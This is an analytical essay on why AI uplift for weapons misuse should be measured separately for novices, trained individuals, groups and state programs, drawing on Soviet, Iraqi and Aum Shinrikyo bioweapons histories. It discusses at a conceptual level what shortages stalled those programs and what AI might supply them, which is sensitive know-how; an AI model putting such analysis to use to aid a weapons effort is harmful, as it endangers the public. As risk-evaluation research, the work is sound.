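# Why AI capability uplift should be measured separately for each class of actor

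## What uplift means and which kinds of actor are compared

Uplift is the extra ability to do something harmful that a person or group gains from AI, compared with what they could do without it. The term became common in AI safety as developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, began testing whether their products could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs and, in some cases, whether to release it.

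Uplift is the change that access to AI causes in an actor's chance, speed or scale of success, measured against the best alternative without it. The baseline is what the same actor could achieve without the AI system, which in most studies means with the internet alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, set up this comparison as an experiment with three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. Uplift is then the score of the people with AI divided by the score of the people without it.

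Both of those scores, the baseline and the result with the tool, depend on the person. A translation app lets a tourist who knows no Portuguese order dinner instead of pointing at a menu. A student with two years of classes gets less from the app on easy sentences but can tell when it has garbled a hard one. A court interpreter may save a few minutes a day. Nobody could therefore say how much the app improves a person's Portuguese without knowing which person is using it.

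The result with AI varies because using a model well is a skill. One of the people who ran a large laboratory trial with novices points out, in an account published by the AI evaluation group METR (2026), that such a trial measures the model's capability and the participants' ability to use it, combined. If a model were so capable that the user merely relayed its output, which the AI-alone condition helps to detect, the assisted score would no longer depend on the person. But a school-leaver and a professor would still start from different baselines, so their uplift would still differ.

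*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how organisations use the word "uplift" differently. The research institute RAND counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) means the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses the term for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gives no methodological definition. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rarely uses it, and then for the change in a model's own performance between versions rather than a change in human performance. "Uplift" also suggests improvement, but a trial can find no effect or a negative one. AI could plausibly have a negative effect, since a confident wrong answer can set a user back.

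The baseline must specify the date of the tools as well as the person using them. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, describes a choice between today's tools and those of a fixed year. As of May 2025, Anthropic compared attackers with full access to a model to attackers with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI used 2021 as its reference point. A baseline of current tools can hide a steady rise in danger, because each new model looks only slightly better than what people already have. A fixed year avoids this problem but becomes less realistic over time.

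The best alternative to a model also differs by actor. Someone working alone would probably use a search engine, while a government can ask its own scientists. A study that used the internet as the baseline for a state program would overstate the uplift, because it would count knowledge the program's scientists already had.

### Risk ratio and absolute gain

Suppose AI raises one actor's chance of success from 1% to 3% and another's from 30% to 45%. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, is 3 for the first actor and 1.5 for the second. The absolute gain, which is the rate with AI minus the rate without it, is 2 percentage points for the first actor and 15 for the second.

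| | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor A | 1% | 3% | 3.0 | 2 percentage points |
| Actor B | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 15 percentage points |

A's uplift from AI is twice B's when measured as a ratio, but B's is seven and a half times A's when measured as an absolute gain. In a thousand attempts by each, AI would add 20 successes for A and 150 for B. Both calculations are correct, but estimating harm requires the absolute gain, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of additional successes.

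Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio as the main measure because it has no units, so it can compare tasks that are scored differently, and because a lay reader can grasp that 5.0 means five times better. But the ratio becomes infinite when the baseline is zero, and they propose treating that result as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest scrutiny. A rise from zero to one success in a thousand attempts would trigger the flag, while B's much larger gain would not.

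High baselines cause the reverse problem, because no success rate can exceed 100%. An actor who succeeds 30% of the time unaided can never show a ratio above about 3.3. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be large enough to detect, but an actor with a baseline above 20% could not reach it however much the AI helped. This ceiling does not apply to speed or volume of output, which their ratio can also compare. A ratio of success rates therefore tends to make weak actors look like the ones AI helps most, and a reader who sees only the ratio cannot tell how much of it comes from the AI and how much from the low starting point.

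### Four classes of actor

An actor class is a set of actors with similar skill, resources and organisation. Four classes cover most of the people governments and developers worry about. The entries below are typical rather than exact. Studies differ on who counts as a novice, but the term broadly means someone with little or no hands-on training in the relevant field.

| | Lone novice | Trained individual | Organised non-state group | State program |
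|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | General education at most | A degree or working experience in the field | Depends on who joins | Specialists in many fields |
| Money | Personal savings | Personal savings, plus the use of an employer's equipment | From very little to many millions of dollars | A public budget |
| Time | Weeks or months | Months or years | Years, if the group holds together | Years or decades |
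| Organisation | None | None, or informal contacts | Leaders and some division of labour | Institutions that outlast their staff |
| Secrecy | Nobody to leak, but no innocent reason for odd purchases | A job that explains the work, and colleagues who may notice | Each new member adds a risk of exposure | Official secrecy at home, foreign intelligence abroad |
| Access to materials | What the public can buy | Restricted goods, through an employer | What it can buy or build for itself | Its own facilities and suppliers |

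*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, gives a more detailed classification based on six attributes: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers. Money ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, time from less than a day to more than six months, and organisation from one person or a tiny group doing everything to an institution of a hundred or more people with formal institutional memory. An actor's profile is its combination of tiers. A small cell of extremists might have little money and no special facilities, but know its subject well and be willing to work for months. Secrecy is not one of Zhang's attributes, but it affects several of them, because an actor in hiding cannot advertise for staff or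 ask a supplier for advice.

Skill alone should be divided into more than two levels. Zhang uses a scheme from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar at George Mason University who has interviewed veterans of the American and Soviet biological weapons programs. In her scheme, novices have a general education but no specific expertise. Sub-experts have advanced theoretical and disciplinary knowledge but no practical experience of weapons development, and experts have both. An eminent university biologist is therefore a sub-expert. The class of trained individuals includes both sub-experts and experts.

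Loose labels for actors cause confusion. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), "moderately capable groups" means hundreds of researchers with doctoral-level ability in biology and the facilities of a research institute or biotechnology company. In the cyberattack section of Amazon's safety policy, as Zhang quotes it, the example of a "moderately skilled actor" is one individual with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. Zhang argues that nobody can reliably interpret an evaluation that does not specify its actor. Two laboratories with different actors in mind may, on this argument, believe they are measuring the same risk when each is measuring a change from a different baseline.

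The classes overlap. A group can hire an expert, and a state can give a group money or a safe place to work. An employee of a government laboratory who acts alone has a state's equipment but no organisation helping them. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a critique of policy debates about synthetic biology (the engineering of living things), objects to the habit of sorting people into legitimate insiders and dangerous outsiders. It reports that discussions repeatedly drifted towards amateurs, while work in well-funded state and military laboratories drew much less attention.

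When an actor moves from one class to another, its baseline changes. A group that recruits a specialist already has some of the knowledge a model might have provided, so the model adds less, or adds something else. AI may also supply some of the expertise that a group would otherwise have to recruit. The Frontier Model Forum describes uplift as bridging the gap in expertise between people with limited training and people with specialised knowledge. In the table, that moves a novice to the right along the row for skill, but it does much less for the rows on money and access to materials.

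### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Some parts of a skill are easier to pass on in writing than others. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down, such as a timetable or the rules of chess. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice or by working with others, and it is hard to pass on in writing. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) starts from his remark that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that people with tacit knowledge often do not know that they have it, so they may fail to pass it on even when they want to.

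In the most influential classification of tacit knowledge, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds (*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, 2010): relational knowledge, which people could describe if someone made the effort; somatic knowledge, which is held in the body; and collective knowledge, which belongs to a society, like the rules of a language. Riding a bicycle takes somatic knowledge to stay upright and collective knowledge to get through traffic. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins insists that the kinds usually occur together. Machines can take over much of a master baker's work, he says, but they cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because the people who eat bread set that standard.

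Revill and Jefferson carried Collins's scheme into the study of biological weapons, with slightly different names and, in one case, a different meaning. Jefferson and colleagues repeat their definitions, which the later literature has largely kept:

- **Weak** tacit knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has done so, because they were unable or unwilling or it was impractical. A family recipe says to bake a cake for forty minutes and leaves out that the family's oven runs hot.
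- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is what a body can do and a learner can acquire only by doing it. Balancing on a bicycle is the standard example.
- **Communal** tacit knowledge grows between experts from different fields who work together. A carpenter, a plumber and an electrician who have fitted twenty kitchens as a team know where one trade's work will get in another's way, and none of them could write out the whole of it alone.

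Collins's collective knowledge belongs to a whole society and communal knowledge to a team, a difference that affects what to expect of AI. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) suggested that AI assistants might lower the barriers of weak tacit knowledge, by supplying unwritten tips, and of communal tacit knowledge, by drawing on many disciplines at once. It suggested they might do little about muscle memory. Collins is more sceptical. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises a 2026 argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using judgements formed in conversation within small, closed groups of experts, and that language models currently have no access to those conversations. The two positions are compatible, because a model may combine the textbook contents of five disciplines and still lack information about which results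 the specialists in each have privately stopped believing.

These kinds describe why knowledge is hard to write down, not how long it takes to learn. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak point out in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, that people pick up some bodily skills fairly quickly with practice, and that some expert judgement takes years to learn but may not be necessary for a dangerous result. They would rather rank skills by difficulty, and they add that communal knowledge can in principle be reduced to the weak or the somatic kind.

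### The binding constraint

An actor's binding constraint is the shortage that stops it from doing more, so relieving any other shortage changes little. For example, a restaurant with forty seats and a kitchen that can cook for sixty is constrained by its seats, and a bigger kitchen will not let it serve more diners. If the owner adds thirty seats, the kitchen becomes the binding constraint.

The same reasoning explains how one model can help one actor a great deal and another not at all. If an actor has money, materials and willing helpers but lacks a piece of knowledge, a model that supplies it may make the difference between failure and success. An actor who already has the knowledge but cannot get the materials gains little from that information. But actors can sometimes use what they have plenty of to make up for what they lack. They can use money to buy expertise, for example, or use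 spare time to practice. Secrecy limits these substitutions, because even a rich group cannot hire openly.

Analysts can misjudge what limits an actor. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, policymakers thought about biological weapons as they had about nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium or plutonium that is scarce and hard to make. The materials and equipment for biological weapons are mostly dual use, meaning that they also serve ordinary medicine and industry, and are much easier to buy, so policymakers concluded that the weapons must be easy to make. She holds that the scarce resource in biology is know-how, not materials or equipment. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* extends this criticism to assessments of AI, arguing that they give too much weight to explicit knowledge and too little to tacit knowledge and to the work of joining the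 stages of a program into something that functions.

Different actors also face different constraints. On Zhang's scale of infrastructure, the first obstacle is getting into a restricted facility. Someone who has got in is then constrained by a lack of control, because the facility's owner can withdraw permission. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera applies the term to practical laboratory know-how in general. Jia and colleagues think that view overstates the difficulty of basic laboratory skills. The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices is directly relevant to this dispute.

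Before quoting an uplift figure for any actor, historical or experimental, we should ask what that actor was short of and whether AI can supply it.

### One figure or several

The claim under test is that a single uplift figure is misleading. Suppose a lone novice lacks basic technique, a trained individual lacks one specialism, a group lacks people who can work together, and a state lacks very little that a chatbot could provide. A figure for one of them would then be little guide to the others, and an average of all four would not describe any of them accurately. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* partly supports this claim. It advises researchers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration of people, task and system, and to say what further evidence would extend the result. Some critics of the focus on novices argue that trained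 people may benefit from a new model well before novices do, because they can tell a good answer from a bad one. In that case, a study of novices would provide a late warning.

The opposing view is that measuring uplift for novices is enough, because they are the case that matters. The simplest argument for this is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would want to commit mass murder, whatever their education. A country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, while a profession of 200,000 would most likely contain none. Experts could also already do much of what a model might teach them. Zhang, who wants every class of actor profiled, grants that an actor with deep expertise needs only marginal help.

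In practice, developers have largely followed the rival claim. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found that developers fully agreed only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled actors, though several also had thresholds for highly skilled ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), major developers released some recent models with stronger safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices create biological weapons. Novices are also easier to study. METR's author writes that teams of experts are harder to recruit and that success in novel research is harder to define than success in following an established procedure.

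A subtler version of the rival claim accepts that the classes differ but uses the novice figure as a guide to all of them. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that if a repeat of the novice trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. METR's author also thinks the trial holds lessons for many kinds of threat, partly because models that score well in one domain tend to score well in others. But the author says the trial directly addressed only one threat model, and wants pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now.

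A good trial with novices is also informative about specialists, groups and governments if they have all mostly lacked the same thing, because a model that supplies it to novices can supply it to the others. If they have lacked different things, the uplift measured in novices could stay low while the danger from another class of actor rose.

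## The Soviet Union and Iraq: two state programs with different results

The Soviet Union and Iraq both tried to make biological weapons with the budget, specialists and time of a state program. The Soviet Union built up large stocks of several agents, while Iraq, after about twenty years, had bombs that would not have worked. A single figure for the uplift that "a state" gets from AI would have to cover both programs, so it matters why their results differed so much and whether better information would have changed either one.

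### The largest program ever built

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published the standard history of the Soviet program in 2012. Ludgate (2012) writes in *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* that the accepted picture had previously rested on a few, often flawed, primary sources. Leitenberg and Zilinskas instead used interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, papers from the Communist Party's Central Committee, and declassified American and British documents, according to CISSM, the University of Maryland's security studies centre. According to Theriot's review of the book, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the program lasted 65 years and employed 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts its cost at about $35 billion in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*.

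The Soviet program kept losing scientists during its first four decades. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates its start to a secret decree of 1928. In the late 1930s Stalin's purges removed many able microbiologists, including the program's founder, Yakov Fishman, and the secret police made others work as prisoners. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had won Stalin over with doctored crop data, and until 1964 the state forbade Soviet biologists to teach or apply the accepted theory of inheritance. By the late 1960s the program was producing so little that, according to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in it, the military command considered closing it.

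Biologists who wanted money for genetics rescued the Soviet biological weapons program. Their most effective advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Zilinskas reports a possibly apocryphal remark by Ovchinnikov that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". In 1971 a secret edict gave military biotechnology high priority and created an organisation, Biopreparat, to develop it. Historians refer to the work that followed as the program's second generation. Its main purpose was to use genetic engineering, then a new Western technique, to make agents better suited to war than those found in nature.

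Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities in the Soviet program and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* also counts about 50 centres, but notes that some did only part of their work for the program. The figure of 65,000 people therefore probably includes many who spent much of their time on other work. Some of that work was useful, such as the anthrax vaccine that military scientists developed for livestock. Zilinskas reports that Soviet farm animal deaths from anthrax fell from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960.

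*Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012), a set of notes on a talk by Leitenberg, summarizes the program's military results. The program approved twelve products for manufacture, of which the two historians could identify eleven, and factories made some of them by the hundreds of tons. In 1979 anthrax accidentally escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages.

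Historians disagree about the second generation. Replying to her reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that twenty years of lavish spending produced no weapon based on an engineered agent. Zilinskas says that scientists successfully enhanced strains in the same period. They disagree partly because she counts only finished weapons, while Zilinskas also counts research results, such as a strain with a new property in an institute's collection. By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's standard, the Soviet program did better with agents it had understood for decades than with the new science it had reorganised to exploit.

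### Biopreparat and the price of secrecy

Biopreparat ran the civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons program and reported to the Ministry of Defence. It passed for a civilian organisation, which was believable because the Soviet Union had a large drugs and food-supplements industry. In 1972 the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, so officials classified the program more highly than nuclear weapons, which were legal. According to Wellerstein, only four people at the top of Mikhail Gorbachev's government knew the full story.

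Zilinskas gives an example of how well this worked. Between 1990 and 1993, the American researcher John Hines and colleagues interviewed senior Soviet planners and analysts about Cold War strategy. The words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the two resulting volumes, although Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist from the program, had defected in 1989 and told British and American officials about it.

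Compartmentalization also separated the people doing the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes in her book that the authorities decided against direct links between institutes so that no one could learn much about the whole program, and that this repeatedly caused trouble when one institute handed its work to the next. Even managers at Biopreparat did not know how the armed forces meant to use what Biopreparat made. They picked up fragments from military scientists while working or relaxing with them, and much of what historians know about the military side comes from that gossip.

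Secrecy limited the program, and it also limits the evidence about it. The Soviet documents remain classified, and the officers who ran the program have either kept silent or denied that it was offensive. Carus (2014), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, admires Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book but calls its omissions significant. The book has nothing on the intelligence services' laboratories, little on the decades just after the Second World War, and almost nothing on the weapons themselves. Carus doubts that such a massive effort produced military capabilities as limited as those the historians could document. If he is right, the program achieved more than the record shows, and the case that it was inefficient is weaker than it looks.

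The best-known insider account, *Biohazard* (1999), needs particular care. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, wrote it with Stephen Handelman. Asked about it at the talk that Wellerstein attended, Leitenberg replied that "some of Alibek is right, some is not". He gave the example of Alibek's claim that the Soviet Union had armed intercontinental missiles with biological weapons. Leitenberg believes that engineers worked on the idea and abandoned it. The figure of "hundreds of tons" of anthrax in the introduction to Eden and colleagues' roundtable also comes from a Soviet defector, by way of a 1998 newspaper report of the defector's warnings. Leitenberg gave a similar total for some of the products in his talk, so the figure may well be right, but the two mentions may not be independent evidence.

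### Iraq's hundred people

Iraq's program, which ran from the 1970s into the 1990s, mostly under Saddam Hussein, was far smaller than the Soviet one and never produced a working weapon. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, it had about a hundred staff and more than $80 million in its last five years. That is about $16 million a year, or roughly $160,000 per person, so it is hard to argue that the program lacked money. She holds that it could also get the materials it needed.

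Staffing was the weak point of Iraq's program. Political scientist Jacques Hymans, reviewing the book in Eden and colleagues' roundtable, takes from it that Iraq began with a reasonably strong scientific base. The regime then weeded out the professionals because it wanted firm loyalists of the ruling Ba'ath Party. Most of the people who did the work were sub-experts with no weapons experience.

Pressure from above made things worse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how leaders in both countries set goals their scientists could not meet and told them to skip stages to save time. Both regimes punished failure harshly, so staff reported results they had not obtained. In her introduction to the roundtable, Lynn Eden notes a parallel in Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's study of Iraq's nuclear program, where frightened scientists and officials gave Saddam Hussein timetables they could not keep. Such a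 program loses the ability to correct its mistakes because the people who could fix them never hear about them.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a subtler problem with procurement that covert programs face in general. Export controls force them to buy equipment from whatever suppliers will sell it. The pieces may not suit one another or the job, and making them work together takes further research, which exposes gaps in the staff's knowledge. A program can therefore have all the equipment on its list and still be unable to use it.

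Outsiders who judge a program by counting its equipment will miss this. Philip Egert, another of the reviewers, blames that habit for the American misjudgement of Iraq that ended in the 2003 invasion. Analysts assumed that programs with similar materials, documents and machines would make similar progress.

### How programs gain expertise and lose it

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley first set out her explanation in a 2012 article, *Barriers to bioweapons*, and expanded it in her book, which draws on two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan.

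She begins by arguing that written procedures leave out their writers' tacit knowledge and are based on the writers' own water supply, instruments and training. Readers can fill the gaps only if they already know a good deal. One of her examples is a disputed 2012 influenza study that took a large team ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but filled eight pages of a journal.

She says that individuals hold some of the missing knowledge, but on a complex project much of it belongs to the team. Some also lies in an organisation's habits and how it divides its work. When a team breaks up, its members keep their own skills but tend to lose what they could do only together.

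Expertise therefore moves mainly when people move. Her main example is the Soviet Union's effort to produce an anthrax weapon at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The Russian institute that had developed the weapon sent detailed protocols and samples, but the staff at Stepnogorsk could not reproduce the work until a team from Russia came and worked beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years of experiments, and the final product differed from the original. The whole transfer took five years, even though it happened inside one country and one program, with every document available.

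Expertise also decays. The historian Alex Spelling, in a review of the book, highlights a case from the American nuclear program. In the early 2000s, the government tried to resume production of a foam material for its Trident missile warheads. Specialists had retired and priorities had shifted since the end of the Cold War, and the project ran into technical trouble and rising costs.

Management determines how much of this knowledge a program keeps. People learn from colleagues whom they see often and trust, and they admit mistakes when it is safe to do so. A secret program tends to create the opposite conditions by scattering its sites, forbidding its staff to talk and recruiting for loyalty. In the 2012 article she argues that these intangible factors constrain small programs in the same way as large ones, and that secrecy tightens the constraints. Even the prospect of an inspection can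 set a program back, because a program that stops work, moves its equipment or destroys its papers may be unable to resume where it left off.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, other governments acted as though the expertise lay with its weapons scientists. The Congressional Research Service reports that thousands of them lost their jobs or most of their income, and that the United States funded civilian research to keep them from selling their services abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the payments partly backfired because they often kept scientists at their old institutes, working with the same colleagues on the same organisms, which preserves a team's knowledge.

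### Testing the argument on the two programs

Stepnogorsk is her best evidence. The two sites had the same documents and the same government, and the main difference was that one had the people who had done the work before. Her essay reports the same pattern for a Soviet smallpox weapon. Still, the comparison is not controlled. A new plant can be late for many reasons, and staff who describe the delay decades later may prefer an explanation that does not reflect badly on their competence.

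The contrast with Iraq is harder for her to explain. She argues that Iraq copied the Soviet style of management, and she calls the Soviet structure the opposite of what using knowledge efficiently requires. Hymans asks how, in that case, the Soviet Union accomplished anything at all. He suggests that the program's size, and the fragmentation she treats as a handicap, may have helped by giving Soviet scientists some freedom. They could avoid Moscow's attention in so vast a network, whereas a hundred people in Iraq could not escape Saddam Hussein's.

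She replies that Soviet scientists were far from free, since the KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility. In South Africa, she adds, the government left its program's scientists alone, and the director used the freedom to enrich himself. She attributes the Soviet results to a long scientific tradition and to particular directors and politicians who worked around the system. But a good idea at one institute rarely reached the others, so the program wasted enormous resources. She also notes that by the 1960s the Soviet program had achieved only about as much as the American one, despite having started twenty years earlier.

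A country's political system did not by itself determine whether its program succeeded. The American program cost about $700 million over 27 years, in a country with free universities and strong industry, yet she judges in her book that it too failed to give the military what it wanted. She blames low priority and divided control, with about a dozen agencies involved in decisions.

Her theory is hard to test partly because it includes three sets of factors inside a program and several outside it, such as foreign help and political support, and they all interact. Two cases, or even five, cannot separate their effects. Alexander Montgomery, the roundtable's fourth reviewer, wanted a table that scored every program on every factor. She answered that it might oversimplify. That is a fair worry, but without something similar it is hard to say what result would count against her theory.

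The evidence for the two countries is also uneven. Her interviews were with American and Soviet veterans, and Iraq shares a chapter of the book with South Africa and the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo. Most of the Soviet testimony comes from the civilian side. Scientists who spent their careers in compartmentalized work can describe how the secrecy hindered them, but they cannot say whether the military institutes, which had older teams and higher clearances, were hindered as much.

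The two cases are good evidence for her claims that documents are not enough and that transferring expertise is slow. They do not establish her claim that bad management explains why Iraq failed, because the Soviet program was badly managed too. The Soviet Union also had a larger program, a deeper pool of scientists and about three times as many years, and a rich state can succeed even if it wastes most of what it spends.

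*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article on nuclear programs in the CIA's journal, is consistent with this reading. It concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a secret program, but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. The same shortage can therefore merely slow one state's program but limit what another's achieves. The Soviet program lasted 65 years and could absorb a five-year delay at Stepnogorsk, but a delay of that length would have taken up a quarter of the Iraqi program's life.

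How far each program fell short also depends on the standard. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts a program as successful once it has a weapon that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that test, the Soviet Union succeeded and Iraq did not. Hymans objects that she is less clear about this in the book, and that the Sverdlovsk leak could have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown toward the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that an accident with an unfinished product is not a weapon. She is right, but Hymans's view is better for estimating danger, because a program can be dangerous for decades even if it never gives its generals what they want.

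### What each state was short of

Some of these shortages were informational, in the sense that a knowledgeable adviser could have relieved them. Others only look that way.

| What was missing | Where | Would information have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Modern genetics | Soviet Union, around 1970 | Partly: the findings were public, but few people could use them |
| Unwritten details of another team's work | Soviet Union, at Stepnogorsk | Partly: visiting colleagues supplied them |
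| A process that suited local conditions | Soviet Union, at Stepnogorsk | No, though good advice might have shortened the trials |
| Experienced specialists | Iraq | Partly: advice can replace some expertise but not practice |
| Contact between teams | Soviet Union | No: the authorities had decided against it |
| Honest reports of failure | Both | No: staff were afraid to give them |

Genetics is the clearest case. Soviet biologists learned about the new methods by reading. Zilinskas quotes Aleksandr Baev, who set up the first Soviet laboratory for the molecular biology and genetics of microorganisms, on the effect of an article he had seen in *Nature* in 1969. But most Soviet microbiologists of the early 1970s did not understand molecular biology, after the state had banned its foundations for a generation. A patient tutor available to every laboratory might have closed that gap faster,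 which would have helped the Soviet Union a good deal because its laboratories were full of people ready to be taught.

The Soviet program regularly followed American work, which was easier because the United States often declassified and published it. Wellerstein warns against treating such copying as easy, because reproducing even a basic design takes a huge amount of effort. Soviet scientists could use the freely available information to skip the search for an approach that worked, but they still had to do the labour of making it work.

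The benefit to Iraq is less certain. A system that could answer specialist questions would have partly made up for the loss of the professionals the regime had removed, but it would not have changed the reasons for removing them. It also would not have made anyone more willing to tell Saddam Hussein that a project had failed, and scientists who feel obliged to report success have little use for advice on what went wrong.

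The Soviet leadership's most expensive mistake was not believing that President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive program in 1969. Wellerstein's notes describe an operation in which the US Army and the FBI had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a vigorous American program. The KGB later told scientists that they were only keeping up with the Americans. Accurate information was available, since reporters had watched the Americans destroy their stocks, but Soviet officials assumed that the United States would cheat because they would have done so themselves.

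### Who gains most from a capable research assistant

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects AI to change less than many people fear. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative*, she writes that every new technology since the 1980s has prompted predictions that it would let untrained people do experts' work, but each has required expertise of its own. She argues that AI's instructions can contain critical errors that a non-expert will not notice, and that even flawless instructions provide only explicit knowledge. Experts can better judge an answer, but they must check it in the laboratory, so she concludes that AI may help them diagnose problems without removing the need for practical work.

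The same premises support a more worrying conclusion about states. If AI is most useful to people who can recognise a bad answer and test a good one, then state programs are best placed to use it, because they already have trained staff and working laboratories. Like Actor B in the earlier example, a state program could show a small risk ratio and a large absolute gain. If it was likely to succeed eventually without AI, the gain would appear as speed or scale. For example, three years of trials at a new site might become one. A test of whether novices can complete a task would not detect this gain. The use of AI by state-linked scientists, which one developer disclosed in 2026, is therefore a separate matter from its use by novices.

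AI might also ease the conflict between secrecy and learning that is central to her argument. Every recruit is a possible leak, and the world learned the full extent of the Soviet program from defectors. A model running on the program's own computers could provide expertise from another discipline without the program having to tell anyone new. With access to every institute's records, it could also identify when one institute had already solved another's problem, which the Soviet structure kept institutes from discovering.

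Leaders who forbade their institutes to talk to one another would probably not have let a single AI system read all their files. Those files would also have been full of invented results, so a model that relied on them would have given confident but useless advice. The states that could gain the most from AI are those whose scientists already tell their superiors the truth. By that measure, the Soviet Union would have gained something at its better institutes and Iraq very little, so even a separate uplift figure for state programs could mislead.

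History may be a poor guide to what a well-run program could do. Montgomery argues that the Soviet effort had so many other problems that its failure to produce engineered weapons is weak evidence about whether genetic engineering could work in a better-run program. The same caution applies to AI. To replace speculation with observation, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes that the US National Academies of Sciences or the National Institutes of Health follow working scientists who use AI and record what it helps them do, where it fails and how they recover. Such a study would measure trained people in equipped laboratories, who are much closer to a state program's staff than novices are.

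## Aum Shinrikyo: a wealthy group that failed with biology and killed with chemistry

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group that tried to make both biological and chemical weapons between 1990 and 1995. Its biological weapons killed nobody, as far as anyone knows, while its chemical weapons killed at least 20 people. The same leaders ran both efforts with the same money and under the same secrecy, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that complicate a comparison of the Soviet Union and Iraq.

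Most of what outsiders know about the weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the group, some of them on death row. A second edition followed a year later, and its Japanese version, *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), lists 25 interviews. According to Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, apparently nobody had questioned the members about biology in any detail before the study. Japanese investigators had cared more about the weapons that caused casualties.

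The interviews have weaknesses. Those in prison lasted an hour at most, and the authorities did not allow recordings. The head of the biological program did not take part, so the account of his failure comes largely from colleagues, who may have found it convenient to blame him.

### Money, recruits and lax policing

Chizuo Matsumoto, who later took the name Shoko Asahara, started Aum as a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. It had about 35 followers in 1986, about 4,000 by the end of 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. The journal article *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts its worldwide membership at about 50,000, most of them in Russia, and its assets at more than $1 billion. The group spent only a small part of that on weapons, and Bleek puts the amount in the millions of dollars. Danzig and colleagues conclude that Aum had ample funds and little trouble getting the information and materials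 its leaders wanted.

Aum also had educated recruits. The six leaders at the centre of the weapons work included a physics graduate who had worked in research at Kobe Steel, an engineer who had briefly joined Japan's space agency, and a doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological program, had done graduate research on viruses at Kyoto University. Masami Tsuchiya, the main chemist, had a master's degree in chemistry. None of the six had a background in weapons, so they were at best sub-experts in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's scheme.

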